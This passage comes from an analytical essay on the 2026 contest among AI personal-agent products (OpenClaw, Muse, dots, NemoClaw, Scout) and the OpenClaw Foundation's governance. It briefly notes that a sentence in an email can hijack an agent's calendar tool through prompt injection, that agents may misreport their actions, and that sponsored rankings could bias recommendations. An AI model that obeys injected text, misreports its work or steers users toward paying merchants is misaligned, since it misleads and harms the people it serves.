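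Neely (2026), in *Meta free-agent economics*, argued that this puts companies that depend on subscriptions at a disadvantage. He wrote that they have to charge $20 a month, and that a rival with transaction revenue "will undercut a subscription every time". He directed the argument at OpenAI, which at first offered dots only to paying users, although Altman told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday". By the same reasoning, OpenClaw is worse off, because it earns nothing from its users' purchases and leaves them to pay for the model.

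Integration can also remove a mark-up. Suppose it costs a model company $5 a month to serve one user. It charges an independent assistant company $8, and that company, which has its own costs and investors, charges the user $12. A company that owns both layers can sell for $10, still earn more than the model company did, and win customers who would not have paid $12. Economists call the stacking of two mark-ups double marginalisation. It affects OpenClaw less than a commercial rival, since OpenClaw's software is free and only the model company's mark-up remains.

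Nobody has yet shown that a free agent can be profitable, though. Meta spent almost $35 billion on servers, data centres and other investment in the third quarter of 2026, and its free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion. Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta would start charging for Muse "somewhat sooner" than it usually does with new products. Sunny K S, in *Meta's Muse AI*, linked the earlier charging to the cost of computing. According to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), a Chinese report on the call, Zuckerberg also aims to make Muse use computing ten times more efficiently within a year and become highly profitable within several years. Until then, advertising profits from Facebook and Instagram pay for much of it, which is an advantage of being a large company with another business. An independent assistant could take a cut of purchases too, without owning a model.

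The more serious objection is that the agent may serve the company's interests over the user's. Neely expects sponsored recommendations and preferred merchants. Altman said in the a16z interview that if a user asked ChatGPT which coffee machine to buy and it recommended the one OpenAI was being paid for instead of the best one, the user's trust "would vanish". He was open to other kinds of advertising.

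Meta addresses part of this by saying that Muse contains no advertisements and does not share conversations with the company's advertising systems. Reece, who regards advertising as a corrupting influence, welcomed the move to transaction fees because it avoids some of advertising's problems. If every shop paid the same rate, Meta would have little reason to favour one seller of coffee machines over another, except that more expensive machines would earn it more. But Meta would earn nothing from shops that refused to pay, so it would have a reason to rank them lower. In July, before Muse came out, Zuckerberg said he expected more of Meta's AI products to work like its advertising system, in which businesses pay for results, and that this would eventually let Meta run an "auction over our compute". If shops end up bidding for the agent's recommendations, Altman's coffee machine problem will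 return.

### Christensen's theory of when integration wins

Both camps can draw on a theory that Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, set out with Michael Raynor in *The Innovator's Solution* (2003). According to the theory, when products fall short of what customers need, customers reward any improvement, and engineers get the most out of the technology by designing the parts around one another. A standard connection between parts would limit performance, because each part would have to work with others its designers had never seen. Integrated companies therefore win at this stage. IBM's mainframe computers of the 1960s are a common example.

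Products tend to improve faster than customers' needs grow. Once a product performs better than customers need, they stop paying extra for performance and begin to care about price, convenience and getting exactly the version they want. Specialists who each make one part can then respond faster than a company that makes everything, and modular products take over, as they did in personal computers.

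For this to happen, the connections between parts must also be good enough. Christensen and Raynor say this requires the buyer of a part to know which of its properties matter, and to be able to measure them and predict how the part will affect the rest of the product.

N47 applied this reasoning to OpenClaw in February without naming Christensen. It argued that integration won in 2023 and 2024 because models were not good enough and nothing was standardised. By 2026, it said, open models had reached 90 per cent of the best models' performance at a fraction of the cost, and open foundations were standardising the protocols that agents use. By that logic, the market should split into layers. Yet the same article quotes a researcher who called OpenClaw "amazing hands for a brain that doesn't yet exist", which suggests the product still falls short.

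Zuckerberg and Steinberger can accept the whole theory and still draw the opposite conclusion. If ordinary people cannot yet rely on an agent, the theory favours integration for now. The disagreement is about whether assistants are good enough, and small differences between models can matter a lot. The dentist request, for example, needed at least seven calls to the model. If each of seven steps goes right 99 times in 100, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds about 93 per cent of the time. At 97 times in 100, it succeeds about 81 per cent of the time, so a difference of two percentage points per step makes the job fail almost three times as often. Both success rates would be higher for a model that notices and corrects its mistakes.

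The connection between model and harness is also only partly standardised. OpenClaw's user can change models with one typed command because the format for text and tool calls is well understood. Behaviour is harder to specify. A harness developer may want a model that never misreports what it has done, but has no simple measure of that to write into a contract. Prompt injection also violates Christensen's condition about prediction, because a sentence in an email can change what the calendar tool does. On this reading, assistants meet Christensen's conditions only for the format of messages.

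Whether an assistant is "good enough" also depends on the user and the task. A programmer who reads logs may accept an agent that fails one time in ten at sorting newsletters, but few people would accept that failure rate for paying bills. Under the theory, both kinds of assistant can therefore succeed at once with different users, which is close to El Maghraoui's view that integration matters more in some domains than in others.

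The iPhone, Altman's favourite product, is a problem for the theory because Apple still integrates it, although phones became good enough for most purposes long ago. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, argued in 2013 that Christensen had generalised from business buyers, who compare specifications and prices. Consumers, he argued, also pay for the experience of using a product, which can never be too good. If he is right, an integrated assistant could keep its appeal indefinitely. But the iPhone did not take the whole market, and most of the world's smartphones run Android, which many manufacturers share.

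Christensen and Raynor added that when one layer becomes interchangeable, profits tend to move to a neighbouring layer that isn't yet good enough for users. In personal computers, the profits went to Microsoft and Intel. If harnesses become interchangeable while models keep improving in ways users notice, the model companies should keep most of the money even in a modular market, as Steinberger predicted. If models become interchangeable first, whoever holds the user's memory and connections is better placed to profit. A laboratory that builds its own assistant doesn't have to guess which will happen, and this may be the soundest commercial reason to build one.

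### What would count against the integrated view

The theory is easy to fit to either outcome after the fact. Someone can say that performance was not yet good enough if integrated assistants win, or that it was already good enough if modular ones win. A fair test has to measure performance separately from sales. Muse's popularity, for example, is poor evidence for joint training, because Muse is also free and Meta can promote it to the 3.6 billion people who use its apps each day.

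A better test would spend several months following people with no technical training. Half would use an integrated assistant and half an independent one with a rented model, all for the same everyday errands. The researchers would count completed errands, actions the user had not authorised, hours spent on setup and repairs, and the full cost, including any subsidy. If the independent assistant did about as well, the arguments from joint training and easy setup would be much weaker for those users. The evidence would be stronger if the result held just after a new model came out, when a company that had prepared its own harness in advance should have its largest lead.

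The argument about costs would fail if independent assistants covered their bills at ordinary API prices, or if integrated ones could cover theirs only by selling influence over what the agent recommends. The argument about responsibility will be tested when an integrated assistant is plainly at fault for a large loss. If the company pays, voluntarily or by court order, users have gained something that OpenClaw cannot give them. If the company's terms of use leave the user to bear the loss, that user is in much the same position as someone running OpenClaw, but less able to see what went wrong.

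## The case for a shared open base with company products on top

A company can sell a finished, supported assistant without writing the harness underneath it. Nvidia, Microsoft and Tencent have built on OpenClaw's code and combined it with things they already sell, such as chips, office software or cloud hosting. Supporters of this arrangement want the harness to be common property that anyone may use and many companies help maintain. The companies would then compete on models, hardware, security and support. El Maghraoui predicted a broadly similar arrangement, "hybrid integration".

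Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has been the most prominent advocate of this approach. At the company's developer conference in March 2026, he likened OpenClaw to Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and called it "the operating system for personal AI", according to The Next Web's *Nvidia turns OpenClaw into an enterprise platform with NemoClaw*. Red Hat, Amazon and Google have earned money for years from products that run on Linux. None of them owns Linux, and they share the cost of maintaining it.

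FitzGerald could welcome this arrangement, since it treats the model and the harness as separable. Zuckerberg's point about ordinary people also still holds, because somebody has to sell them a product that works when they open it. But a company can build on a free harness and keep the rest of its product as closed as Meta's Muse, so sharing the base doesn't determine who owns the assistant layer.

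### Why Nvidia wants the harness to be free

Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink, so that a fall in the price of one increases sales of the other. A harness and a computer are complements for anyone who wants an agent running on the premises day and night. Suppose a small design studio will pay at most $5,000 for such an agent in its first year. If the harness costs $1,000, the studio has no more than $4,000 left for the machine. If the harness is free, the studio can buy a machine for $4,800, and the machine's maker has gained a customer without cutting its price. (The figures are invented.)

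Joel Spolsky, a programmer known for his essays on the software business, summed up the strategy in 2002: "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." One of his examples was IBM, which was spending heavily on open-source software while earning more and more of its money from consulting.

In March, Nvidia wrote that developers and enthusiasts were buying its DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer, or building PCs around its RTX graphics chips to run agents such as OpenClaw. Nvidia was describing demand for its own products, and it opened orders for a larger machine, the DGX Station, on the day it announced its OpenClaw product, NemoClaw. Still, an agent that runs around the clock does need a computer that stays on.

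The same post named token costs as a growing worry for OpenClaw's users. Nvidia offered Nemotron, its family of open models, which run on the user's machine with "no token costs". The user pays for a graphics chip and electricity instead of API calls. If both the harness and the model are free, the computer is the main thing left to buy. Nvidia also supplies chips to companies that rent out models, so it can profit from users who prefer cloud models too.

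NemoClaw installs with one command. OpenClaw supplies the harness, and Nvidia supplies the Nemotron models and OpenShell, an open-source runtime that confines the agent and enforces the owner's rules about files and network connections. A "privacy router" passes requests to outside models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, when the owner's rules allow it. Nvidia called the software alpha-stage at launch and told developers to expect rough edges.

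A free harness helps Nvidia's rivals too. The MacStories reviewer ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini, and Apple made that sale without distributing or funding the software. This may be why Nvidia adapted NemoClaw to its own devices instead of just donating to OpenClaw.

Nvidia has an interest in cheap harnesses generally, and it no longer relies on OpenClaw alone. According to Nvidia, NemoClaw now also runs Hermes, from Nous Research, and Deep Agents, from LangChain. This counts against the hope that OpenClaw will be the one shared base, as Linux is for servers. If several free harnesses divide the market, they will share OpenShell, which Nvidia wrote, when they run inside NemoClaw. Nvidia also advertises the Deep Agents harness as tuned for its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, so an open product now has some of the pairing of model and harness that integrated companies recommend.

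NemoClaw has also moved somewhat away from the personal assistant, and Nvidia now presents it as a collection of blueprints for specialised workplace agents. One example is Cadence, which makes chip-design software and used NemoClaw to cut one kind of design check from weeks to hours. Companies buy more chips than households do, and Huang told every company to have an OpenClaw strategy.

### Microsoft's Scout

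In early March, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella told a Morgan Stanley conference that he could not release OpenClaw because people would see it as "Microsoft launching a virus". He also called it "a fantastic innovation", as Constellation Research's *Microsoft CEO Nadella* (2026) reports. Three months later, Microsoft launched an agent built on OpenClaw. Heath (2026), in *Microsoft embraces OpenClaw*, counted 28 mentions of OpenClaw and five of OpenAI in the keynote at Build, Microsoft's developer conference.

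The agent, Scout, grew out of projects by two Microsoft employees. Omar Shahine had used OpenClaw in his spare time to build a family assistant that handled travel plans and sent reminders, and had given it its own Apple ID and email address. After he showed it to colleagues, Microsoft put him in charge of bringing OpenClaw to its office software. Jakob Werner had written a desktop agent called Clawpilot, which thousands of Microsoft employees downloaded within a couple of weeks. Microsoft describes Clawpilot as only "inspired by" OpenClaw, whereas Scout combines OpenClaw's code with Microsoft's own identity and security systems.

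Microsoft may have changed course because it feared being left behind. Barry, in *Satya Nadella Called OpenClaw a 'Virus.' 3 Months Later, Microsoft Built Scout*, quotes Zbyněk Sopuch, chief technology officer of the data-security firm Safetica, as saying that competitive pressure "will almost always win in the end". Nadella's remark can also be read more kindly, as an objection to Microsoft releasing OpenClaw as it stood. Shahine told Runtime, in *How Microsoft took on the OpenClaw fad*, that Scout is a "much more locked-down version". Shahine said that users had to approve every action that changes something, and that an employer's IT department could manage the agent much as it manages a person.

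At the launch on 2 June, Microsoft (2026) promised to contribute one piece of this work to OpenClaw: a check that any organisation can run to see whether its installation meets its own security rules. It kept the rest for Scout. Each Scout agent has an account in Entra, Microsoft's directory of a company's staff and software, and follows the data rules the employer sets in Purview, another Microsoft product. The middle position recommends this division of labour, with a common tool in the shared code and the expensive controls in the paid product.

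Microsoft's complement is its office software. Scout reads a worker's email, calendar, Teams chats and files, so it makes a Microsoft 365 subscription more useful. Early users also needed a GitHub Copilot Business or Enterprise licence, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Scout, New Enterprise Autopilot Built on OpenClaw, Announced at Build 2026* (2026). Shahine would not tell Runtime in June how Microsoft planned to charge, but he said such agents use a lot of computing because "the really good models" are expensive.

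Users have less say over the model in Scout than in OpenClaw. Microsoft's guide for the June preview explains how to change permissions, delete memories and write new skills, but it describes no setting for the model. Scout sends requests through GitHub Copilot, which may pass them to outside suppliers. Microsoft warns that some Microsoft 365 protections, including those on how long data is kept and in which region, don't apply to what GitHub Copilot processes. An employer that chose Scout to have one accountable supplier therefore has to read two sets of terms, Microsoft's and those of its subsidiary GitHub.

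By November, Microsoft had announced a broader product called Autopilot, a name it had used in June for the whole category of agents that included Scout. Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026) describes an agent with its own cloud computer that can build an expense report from emailed receipts and ask before submitting it. Customers have to accept usage-based billing, so Microsoft earns more as the agent does more. The announcement does not mention OpenClaw, so it is unclear how much of the open code Autopilot contains. OpenClaw's MIT licence lets Microsoft build a closed product from the code, whereas Linux's licence requires a company that distributes a modified version to publish its changes.

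Microsoft does not want to depend on one model company either. Spataro (2026) wrote in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* that "no single lab is the best at everything". Copilot, which includes Autopilot, automatically chooses a model for each task, but employees can also pick one from OpenAI or Anthropic if their employer allows it.

Interchangeable models suit Microsoft because it keeps its customers through their work data. Work IQ, the system that supplies Scout with information about who works with whom and on what, draws on the emails, meetings and files that customers already keep with Microsoft. Nadella told the Morgan Stanley audience that "the context layer should be decoupled" from the models, and that Work IQ was in effect Microsoft's own frontier model. Scout stores its memories in the employee's OneDrive, inside the employer's account, whereas the equivalent files in OpenClaw belong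 to the user. An employee who changes jobs would presumably leave Scout's memories behind.

Planning documents obtained by 404 Media and described by Barry labeled the first phase of the Scout rollout "Make people addicted". The plan was to build up skills and tools that make people "depend on it daily". One employee called the language very troubling, while another thought that most large technology companies want the same thing but don't write it down. The documents show that a company can build on a free harness and still plan for users to find it hard to leave, so FitzGerald's complaint about lock-in applies to Scout almost as well as it does to ChatGPT.

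### The Chinese products

Tencent and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) had announced services based on OpenClaw by March. Tencent makes WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, and sells cloud computing, so it can profit from agents whichever model they use. Zhipu trains its own models, and a free harness brings it customers for them.

FitzGerald lists Zhipu's AutoClaw, Moonshot AI's Kimi Claw and Xiaomi's Miclaw as "equivalents" of OpenClaw. That word could describe a copy of the code or a new program that does the same job, so it doesn't establish that Moonshot and Xiaomi use OpenClaw's code. Using the code also doesn't guarantee that people can choose their model. A company that packages it can remove the model menu, or keep the menu and rely on most people never opening it.

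| Product | Runs OpenClaw's code? | Can the user change the model? | What the company also sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoClaw (Nvidia) | Yes, as one of three harnesses | Yes | Chips and computers |
| Scout (Microsoft) | Yes | No setting described in the June guide | Office software, GitHub Copilot |
| Tencent's services | Yes | Unclear | Cloud computing |
| AutoClaw (Zhipu) | Probably, since Zhipu announced OpenClaw-based services | Unclear | Its own models |
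| Kimi Claw (Moonshot) | Unclear | Unclear | Its own models |
| Miclaw (Xiaomi) | Unclear | Unclear | Phones and home devices |

China's government restricted OpenClaw in state agencies and banks in March, while several local governments offered to help build an industry around it. Besides packaging the code, Tencent pays full-time maintainers to work on OpenClaw's security and stability and on the ClawHub registry, and its security team reports vulnerabilities to the project.

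### The OpenClaw Foundation

If competitors share a harness, someone has to decide what goes into it. The OpenClaw Foundation has had that job since July 2026. It is a 501(c)(3) organisation, the American legal form for charities, so it has no shareholders and can't pay out profits. In the launch post, OpenClaw promised to keep the code open, independent and under the MIT licence.

The Foundation started with ten named employees. Six are engineers, led by Vincent Koc as chief architect, and four work on partnerships, finance, community and hiring. Dave Morin, a technology investor, is its chairperson. The staff are a small share of the people working on OpenClaw, which had at least 2,782 code contributors by August.

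The University of Michigan is the largest donor and has set up an Institute for Agentic Computing as an academic home for the software. The other major donors named at the launch were OpenAI, Offline Holdings and the Lobster Computer Company. Red Hat has a team working on the project, including a core maintainer, and Vercel, Cloudflare and GitHub provide infrastructure. The Foundation also convenes councils on shared problems, such as how an agent should prove its identity.

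Morin and Steinberger, who signed OpenClaw's launch post, hope to make the project "the Switzerland of AI", a neutral place for competing laboratories to connect their models. The software already allows this, and the Foundation says it works with more than 30 organisations, including every major AI laboratory. Michigan, the largest donor, doesn't sell an assistant.

OpenAI's involvement makes it harder for the shared base to be neutral. OpenAI gives money to the Foundation, supports the project's use of AI models, and provided Codex Security, a tool for finding weaknesses in code. It also employs Steinberger, who leads a team there called Claw Labs that works on improvements shared between OpenAI's products and OpenClaw. The launch post says that "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones," so the final say over a project meant to be neutral belongs to an employee of one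 of the companies that want to use it.

Steinberger says in response that OpenAI hired him but did not buy OpenClaw, and that the Foundation has sponsors, not owners. Morin has said that the Foundation will protect the project's independence wherever Steinberger works. Both statements are compatible with the facts, but they describe intentions. Kubernetes, the free program for managing software across many machines, limits employees of any one company to a third of the seats on its steering committee, which is a firmer safeguard. The OpenClaw Foundation also has a technical steering committee, but its launch post includes no rule for overruling Steinberger if his employer's interests and the project's diverge.

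Those interests differ. For Nvidia, OpenClaw is only a complement. For OpenAI, it is a complement when a user pays to connect a GPT model, but a competitor when the user connects DeepSeek or would otherwise have subscribed to OpenAI's dots. OpenAI might therefore want OpenClaw to thrive among programmers who buy its models but remain a little too difficult for everyone else. No one has produced evidence that OpenAI has acted on this motive. Making Codex the default loop for OpenAI models might look like favouritism, but it might also be the natural way to run them, and users can switch it off.

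Bias would more likely appear in small decisions than in a change of licence. The setup screen might suggest one supplier first, for instance, or OpenAI's new models might get support on the first day and a rival's only weeks later. Outsiders can check for this because the code and its history are public, but not for how much of the Foundation's budget comes from OpenAI, since the launch announcement gave no amounts.

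The Foundation cites Linux, Apache and Mozilla as projects that endured because a neutral steward supported them, but Mozilla's history shows that such a steward can come to depend on a competitor's money. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has for years relied on payments from Google, its main competitor. In 2025 Mozilla's finance chief testified in an American court that Google provided about 85 per cent of Firefox's revenue, and that losing it could put Firefox out of business. Firefox stayed open throughout, but Mozilla ended up arguing in court against a ban on these payments.

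### Whether a dissatisfied company could leave

Open code can serve its largest sponsor even if the licence never changes. Android is the best-documented example. Google gives away the core of Android, and anyone may modify it, as Amazon did for its Fire tablets. But most phone buyers also want Google's app store, which isn't part of the open code. In 2018 the European Commission found that Google let manufacturers install its apps only if they promised not to sell any device running an unapproved version of Android. The Commission concluded that this had kept several large manufacturers from selling devices with Amazon's version, and fined Google €4.34 billion. The EU's General Court upheld most of the decision in 2022 and slightly reduced the fine.

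The comparison with Android exaggerates OpenAI's position, because Google ran Android itself, without an independent foundation. But it is still relevant to the usual reassurance that anyone unhappy with an open-source project's steward can fork the code, meaning copy it and develop the copy separately. OpenClaw's licence lets anyone do this without asking permission. GitHub users had made 47,700 copies by early March, but most copies on GitHub belong to people who want to try a change, and very few become rival products.

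A fork of OpenClaw would lose less than a fork of Android. A new registry could often copy the skills, if their licences allowed it, and users' workspace files would work as before. The group that forked it would lose the name, the Foundation's staff and whatever computing OpenAI provides. It would also have to find and fix security faults itself, in a program that can read its user's email.

Microsoft, Nvidia and Tencent have the engineers to maintain their own copy of OpenClaw, and all three already maintain code around it. OpenAI has to consider that they might leave together if it pushed its own interests too far. Nvidia wants models to be cheap and Microsoft wants them to be interchangeable, so both have reason to watch for changes that favour GPT. None of the three has the same reason to defend a user's right to leave its own product. Microsoft, for example, is unlikely to pay for a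 tool that moves Scout's memory out of OneDrive. A person running OpenClaw at home is as free to copy the code as Microsoft is, but would depend on someone else to keep the copy secure.

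## What rivals built after OpenClaw, and how many people use it

Microsoft and Nvidia say they use OpenClaw's code. Its influence on companies that wrote their own assistants is harder to establish. By the autumn of 2026, Meta, OpenAI and others offered agents that worked in the background and reported back by chat, as OpenClaw had done since January, but some of these companies had been working on agents before OpenClaw existed. Meta has publicly admitted the influence. For other products, the evidence is a report from unnamed insiders, or just a launch date after OpenClaw became famous. A launch date alone is weak evidence, because companies often reach the same idea at about the same time.

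### OpenAI hires OpenClaw's author

Meta and OpenAI both wanted Steinberger. Fortune reported that Mark Zuckerberg had approached him personally. At the time, Steinberger was losing up to $10,000 a month on servers, and OpenClaw's sudden fame had exhausted him so much that he nearly deleted the project. On 15 February 2026, he announced that he had chosen OpenAI.

Just before the announcement, Lessin, Drew and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI in Advanced Talks to Hire OpenClaw Founder* that OpenAI was also in talks with "a handful" of other people who maintained the software. Their sources, two people directly involved in the talks, expected the group to work on personal agents and other products. According to The Decoder, Altman called Steinberger a genius and expected his work to quickly become a core part of OpenAI's product line.

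Claw Labs, the team Steinberger now leads at OpenAI, exists partly to pass ideas between OpenClaw and OpenAI's products. But OpenClaw's July post about its foundation gives no example of a ChatGPT feature that came from this exchange.

OpenAI announced an agent with a computer in the cloud four months before Steinberger wrote OpenClaw's first code. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), published on 17 July 2025, describes an agent with "its own computer" that could plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. OpenClaw contributed an agent that keeps running between jobs, works through the user's ordinary chat apps, and stores its name, personality and memory in a few text files. OpenClaw is therefore a more likely source for these features in later products than for the cloud computer.

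### Muse and the matching files

Months before Meta launched Muse, Gizmodo's *Meta Reportedly Building OpenClaw-Like Agent Called ‘Hatch’* relayed a report in The Information, based on "people familiar with the efforts", that Meta was building a consumer version of OpenClaw. One reason was that OpenClaw was "far too complicated for most non-technical users". Claw Times wrote that Meta hoped to finish testing Hatch internally by the end of June. Muse, which came out in the United States on 8 September, fits the description in these reports.

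Better evidence came two weeks later from Ansh Nanda, a user who co-founded an AI app company. 华尔街见闻's *上线12天跑赢ChatGPT，Meta爆款AI自曝老底，灵魂文件来自OpenClaw* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports the exchange. Nanda asked Muse whether it was based on OpenClaw. Muse replied that it didn't know, and that its documents described it only as Meta's Muse, running on the Muse Spark model. Nanda then told Muse to download OpenClaw's public code and compare it with its own system files, one by one.

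Muse listed SOUL.md, MEMORY.md, USER.md and IDENTITY.md in its home folder, the same names that OpenClaw uses. It also listed BOOTSTRAP.md, which OpenClaw uses only once, when a new assistant first starts. Muse described its SOUL.md as a shortened version of OpenClaw's template, with the central sentences almost word for word the same. Nanda posted the result and described Muse as OpenClaw for ordinary people.

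Shared wording is stronger evidence of copying than shared file names. Two teams might both decide to store memories in a file called MEMORY.md, but they would be unlikely to write the same sentences as OpenClaw's template for SOUL.md. The template opens by telling the model that it is not a chatbot and is becoming someone. It tells the model to do the job without polite filler, to have opinions, and to look for an answer before asking the user. It also reminds the model that it is a guest in someone's life, with access to their messages and perhaps their home.

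Nat Friedman, who runs product at Meta's AI laboratory and is a former chief executive of GitHub, replied on 22 September that his team had built Muse from scratch, but that OpenClaw had definitely inspired it as a product. He had tried OpenClaw in January and bought several hundred Mac minis so that the laboratory's staff could run it. He called Steinberger a genius and said Meta wanted Muse to be something like OpenClaw that was safe, easy to use and able to serve billions of people. When someone asked why even the file names and the text of SOUL.md were nearly identical, he answered that Meta thought Steinberger had got those things exactly right. Begeek's *Meta ne le cache plus* (2026) also reported that OpenClaw had heavily inspired Muse and that Meta claimed to have written the software from scratch.

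Friedman's answer establishes the copying, because he accepted the premise and defended the choice. Muse's own comparison would not be enough to prove it, since language models sometimes invent details and Nanda's question had told Muse what he expected to find. Friedman's admission covers the idea of the product and the way it organises its files, and probably some of their text, but not the program that runs the agent. Only his word supports the claim that Meta built that program "from scratch", because nobody outside Meta has Muse's source code to check and Meta has published no comparison. The claim is plausible, since the loop of model calls and tool calls is common knowledge among engineers and Meta had to build its own system of cloud machines anyway.

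The MIT licence lets anyone copy the code if they keep the copyright notice, so Meta's borrowing raises at most a small question about credit, and Friedman gave credit publicly.

OpenClaw users keep their text files when they change models, and FitzGerald relied on those files when he called lock-in a design choice. Meta adopted the same files but put them on a machine in its own cloud, where its own model reads them. A design from a modular project therefore works well in an integrated one too. El Maghraoui can still point out that a community of volunteers worked out what a personal agent should look like before one of the world's richest companies did. But Meta didn't keep the openness of the original design, and it had no particular reason to.

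### Dots

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September, three weeks after Muse. A user gives a dot a goal and sets limits on what it may do on its own, and the dot then works in the background and contacts the user when it needs a decision (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*).

Each dot runs on GPT-6 Astra and has its own cloud computer, which the user can open at any time to see what the dot is doing. Dots can also access more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins and, with the user's permission, work on the user's laptop (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). People can message or call their dot in ChatGPT, or reach it through Slack and Microsoft Teams. Texting was due to be added later (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*).

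A dot also looks for work when it has none. OpenAI limits it to reading while it does this, so it can't send messages or change anything. One early tester had forgotten to bill a publication for his work. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for him to approve it before sending it.

ClawBeat's *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (2026), an AI-written summary of the newsletter Ben's Bites, describes a dot as a never-ending chat that hands out jobs. The dot opens separate chats in Codex or ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agents for programming and office tasks, and reports back when they finish. Talking to the dot doesn't count towards the user's limits, but the chats it opens do. The summary contrasts this design with OpenClaw's, which relies on text files for personality and memory.

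Dots are far too expensive for most people. ClawBeat's *Full Guide to OpenAI dots* (2026) lists three levels of ChatGPT Pro that include them, at $100, $200 and $500. Reports differ on the business plans. Fried says Business and Enterprise customers get dots at launch, while Riley mentions only Business Premium. Each user starts with one dot. Fried described the early customers as mostly developers, roughly the same group that adopted OpenClaw.

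Most of the press called dots an answer to Muse, and neither Fried nor Riley mentions OpenClaw. The two products do compete, but OpenAI is unlikely to have built dots in three weeks, so Muse doesn't explain where the product came from. Altman said on stage that the inspiration was the assistants in films. Dots do share OpenClaw's most recognisable features: they stay on, message their owner first, and take a name that the owner chooses. OpenAI had also hired OpenClaw's author seven months earlier to work on this kind of product. Some influence is therefore very likely, but OpenAI has made no admission comparable to Friedman's, and it was already heading this way with ChatGPT agent.

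### The other assistants

The earliest product to use OpenClaw's name came from Kris Marszalek, an entrepreneur who had bought the web address ai.com for $70 million. In February, within two weeks of OpenClaw becoming famous, he advertised the site during the Super Bowl, the most expensive advertising slot on American television, and promoted it as the first easy and secure implementation of OpenClaw. Willison found that visitors to the site could only reserve a name, and judged it vaporware.

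The evidence that OpenClaw influenced Anthropic is mixed. Drew wrote in *Claude is Gaining on OpenClaw* that Claude's agents had gained many of the features that made OpenClaw a sensation, including taking over a person's computer and accepting commands through chat apps such as Telegram. Anthropic had let developers try computer use in October 2024, long before OpenClaw, so OpenClaw might have influenced only the timing of the wider release. It is more likely to have influenced control through Telegram, since most OpenClaw users gave their orders that way. i-SCOOP reports that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, went on general release in April 2026, but Anthropic had put out a preview in mid-January, before most people had heard of OpenClaw.

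Google also had two agents before OpenClaw existed, so neither can be a response to it. The company showed Project Mariner, an agent that operates a web browser, in December 2024, and offered Gemini Agent to subscribers on its top plan in November 2025, about a week before Steinberger wrote his first code for OpenClaw.

In June 2024, Apple promised a Siri that could act inside apps, but then postponed it. The rebuilt Siri of 2026 is therefore the late result of an old plan. Fried doesn't consider it really an agent yet, but it is hard to leave out because it is on every iPhone.

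Instinct, an assistant from a start-up, and Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, are closer to OpenClaw in function. ClawBeat's *The tech battle to build your AI assistant* (2026), which summarises an Axios article, describes Instinct as connecting to its user's email, messages, screen, audio and location. It can also make phone calls and has its own email addresses. Grok Bot runs agents continuously on cloud computers and signs in to the user's apps. Both were competing with Muse by September. The resemblance and timing suggest that OpenClaw influenced them, but unlike Meta, neither company has admitted it.

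OpenClaw's documented influence is strong for Muse and for products that use its code, such as Scout, and fairly strong for OpenAI. Elsewhere, it may mainly have shown companies that people wanted this kind of agent, which would have led them to speed up existing plans. That would still be real influence, but it is hard to document because executives seldom explain why they speed up a launch.

### What the usage figures count

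OpenClaw's supporters often cite its number of stars on GitHub, the website where its developers publish the code. Anyone with an account can star a project, much like bookmarking a web page. Willison counted 196,000 stars in mid-February, 82 days after the first code. A slide that Steinberger showed at a start-up event gives 384,000. That figure must be from a later date, because it is almost twice Willison's, so 华尔街见闻 is wrong to caption the slide as the result of OpenClaw's first 60 days.

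Most users get OpenClaw through npm, a public registry of software packages that publishes each package's download count. The OpenClaw Newsletter (2026) reported 1.9 million downloads a week in March. In July, the Foundation wrote of 4.5 million "new claws being born every week"; a claw is one OpenClaw assistant.

The research firm Apptopia has estimated installs of the Muse app, and there are also figures for how many people used it. ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026), which summarises The Decoder, gives the first-week counts. Osmonbekov's report gives Zuckerberg's later total of more than 10 million.

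| Date (2026) | Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | OpenClaw: 196,000 stars | Willison | GitHub accounts that bookmarked the project |
| March | OpenClaw: 1.9 million a week | OpenClaw Newsletter | Downloads of the package from npm |
| July | OpenClaw: 4.5 million a week | OpenClaw | "New claws", with no method given |
| By September | OpenClaw: 384,000 stars | 华尔街见闻, from Steinberger's slide | GitHub accounts that bookmarked the project |
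| First week from 8 September | Muse: over 500,000 users, 2 million prompts | ClawBeat | People who used it, and requests they made |
| September | Muse: over 250,000 a day | ClawBeat | People active on a given day |
| First 12 days from 8 September | Muse: about 2.8 million | 华尔街见闻, from Apptopia | Estimated app installs |
| 20 September | Muse: nearly 360,000 | 华尔街见闻, from Apptopia | Estimated downloads in one day |
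| Autumn | Muse: over 10 million | Zuckerberg, in Osmonbekov's report | People who have used it |

Reports on the launch of dots did not include user numbers. OpenAI limits dots to its more expensive plans, so dots probably has far fewer users than Muse.

The Foundation's figure would mean that OpenClaw was gaining users almost three times as fast as Muse, which had 2.8 million installs in twelve days according to Apptopia, or about 1.6 million a week. Ten weeks at the Foundation's rate would have produced 45 million new assistants. It is very hard to believe that so many people had connected a chat bot, a model and a set of permissions on their own machines, when even OpenClaw's biggest fans agree that this is difficult.

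More likely, one person can account for many claws. Someone might try OpenClaw on a laptop, move it to a Mac mini, and start again after breaking it. Developers also create copies automatically to test their code, and each may last only minutes. The Foundation doesn't say whether it counts these copies.

If the count comes from downloads, updates inflate it further. By the summer, OpenClaw's developers had shipped 106 releases in 230 days, so a single user who installed every one would have added about three downloads a week to npm's total.

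GitHub stars are also an unreliable measure of use, because starring a project takes little effort and doesn't require installing it. Stars also stay in place after people lose interest, so the total can rise even in months when users are leaving. The total is still evidence that many programmers, who make up most of GitHub's membership, noticed the project.

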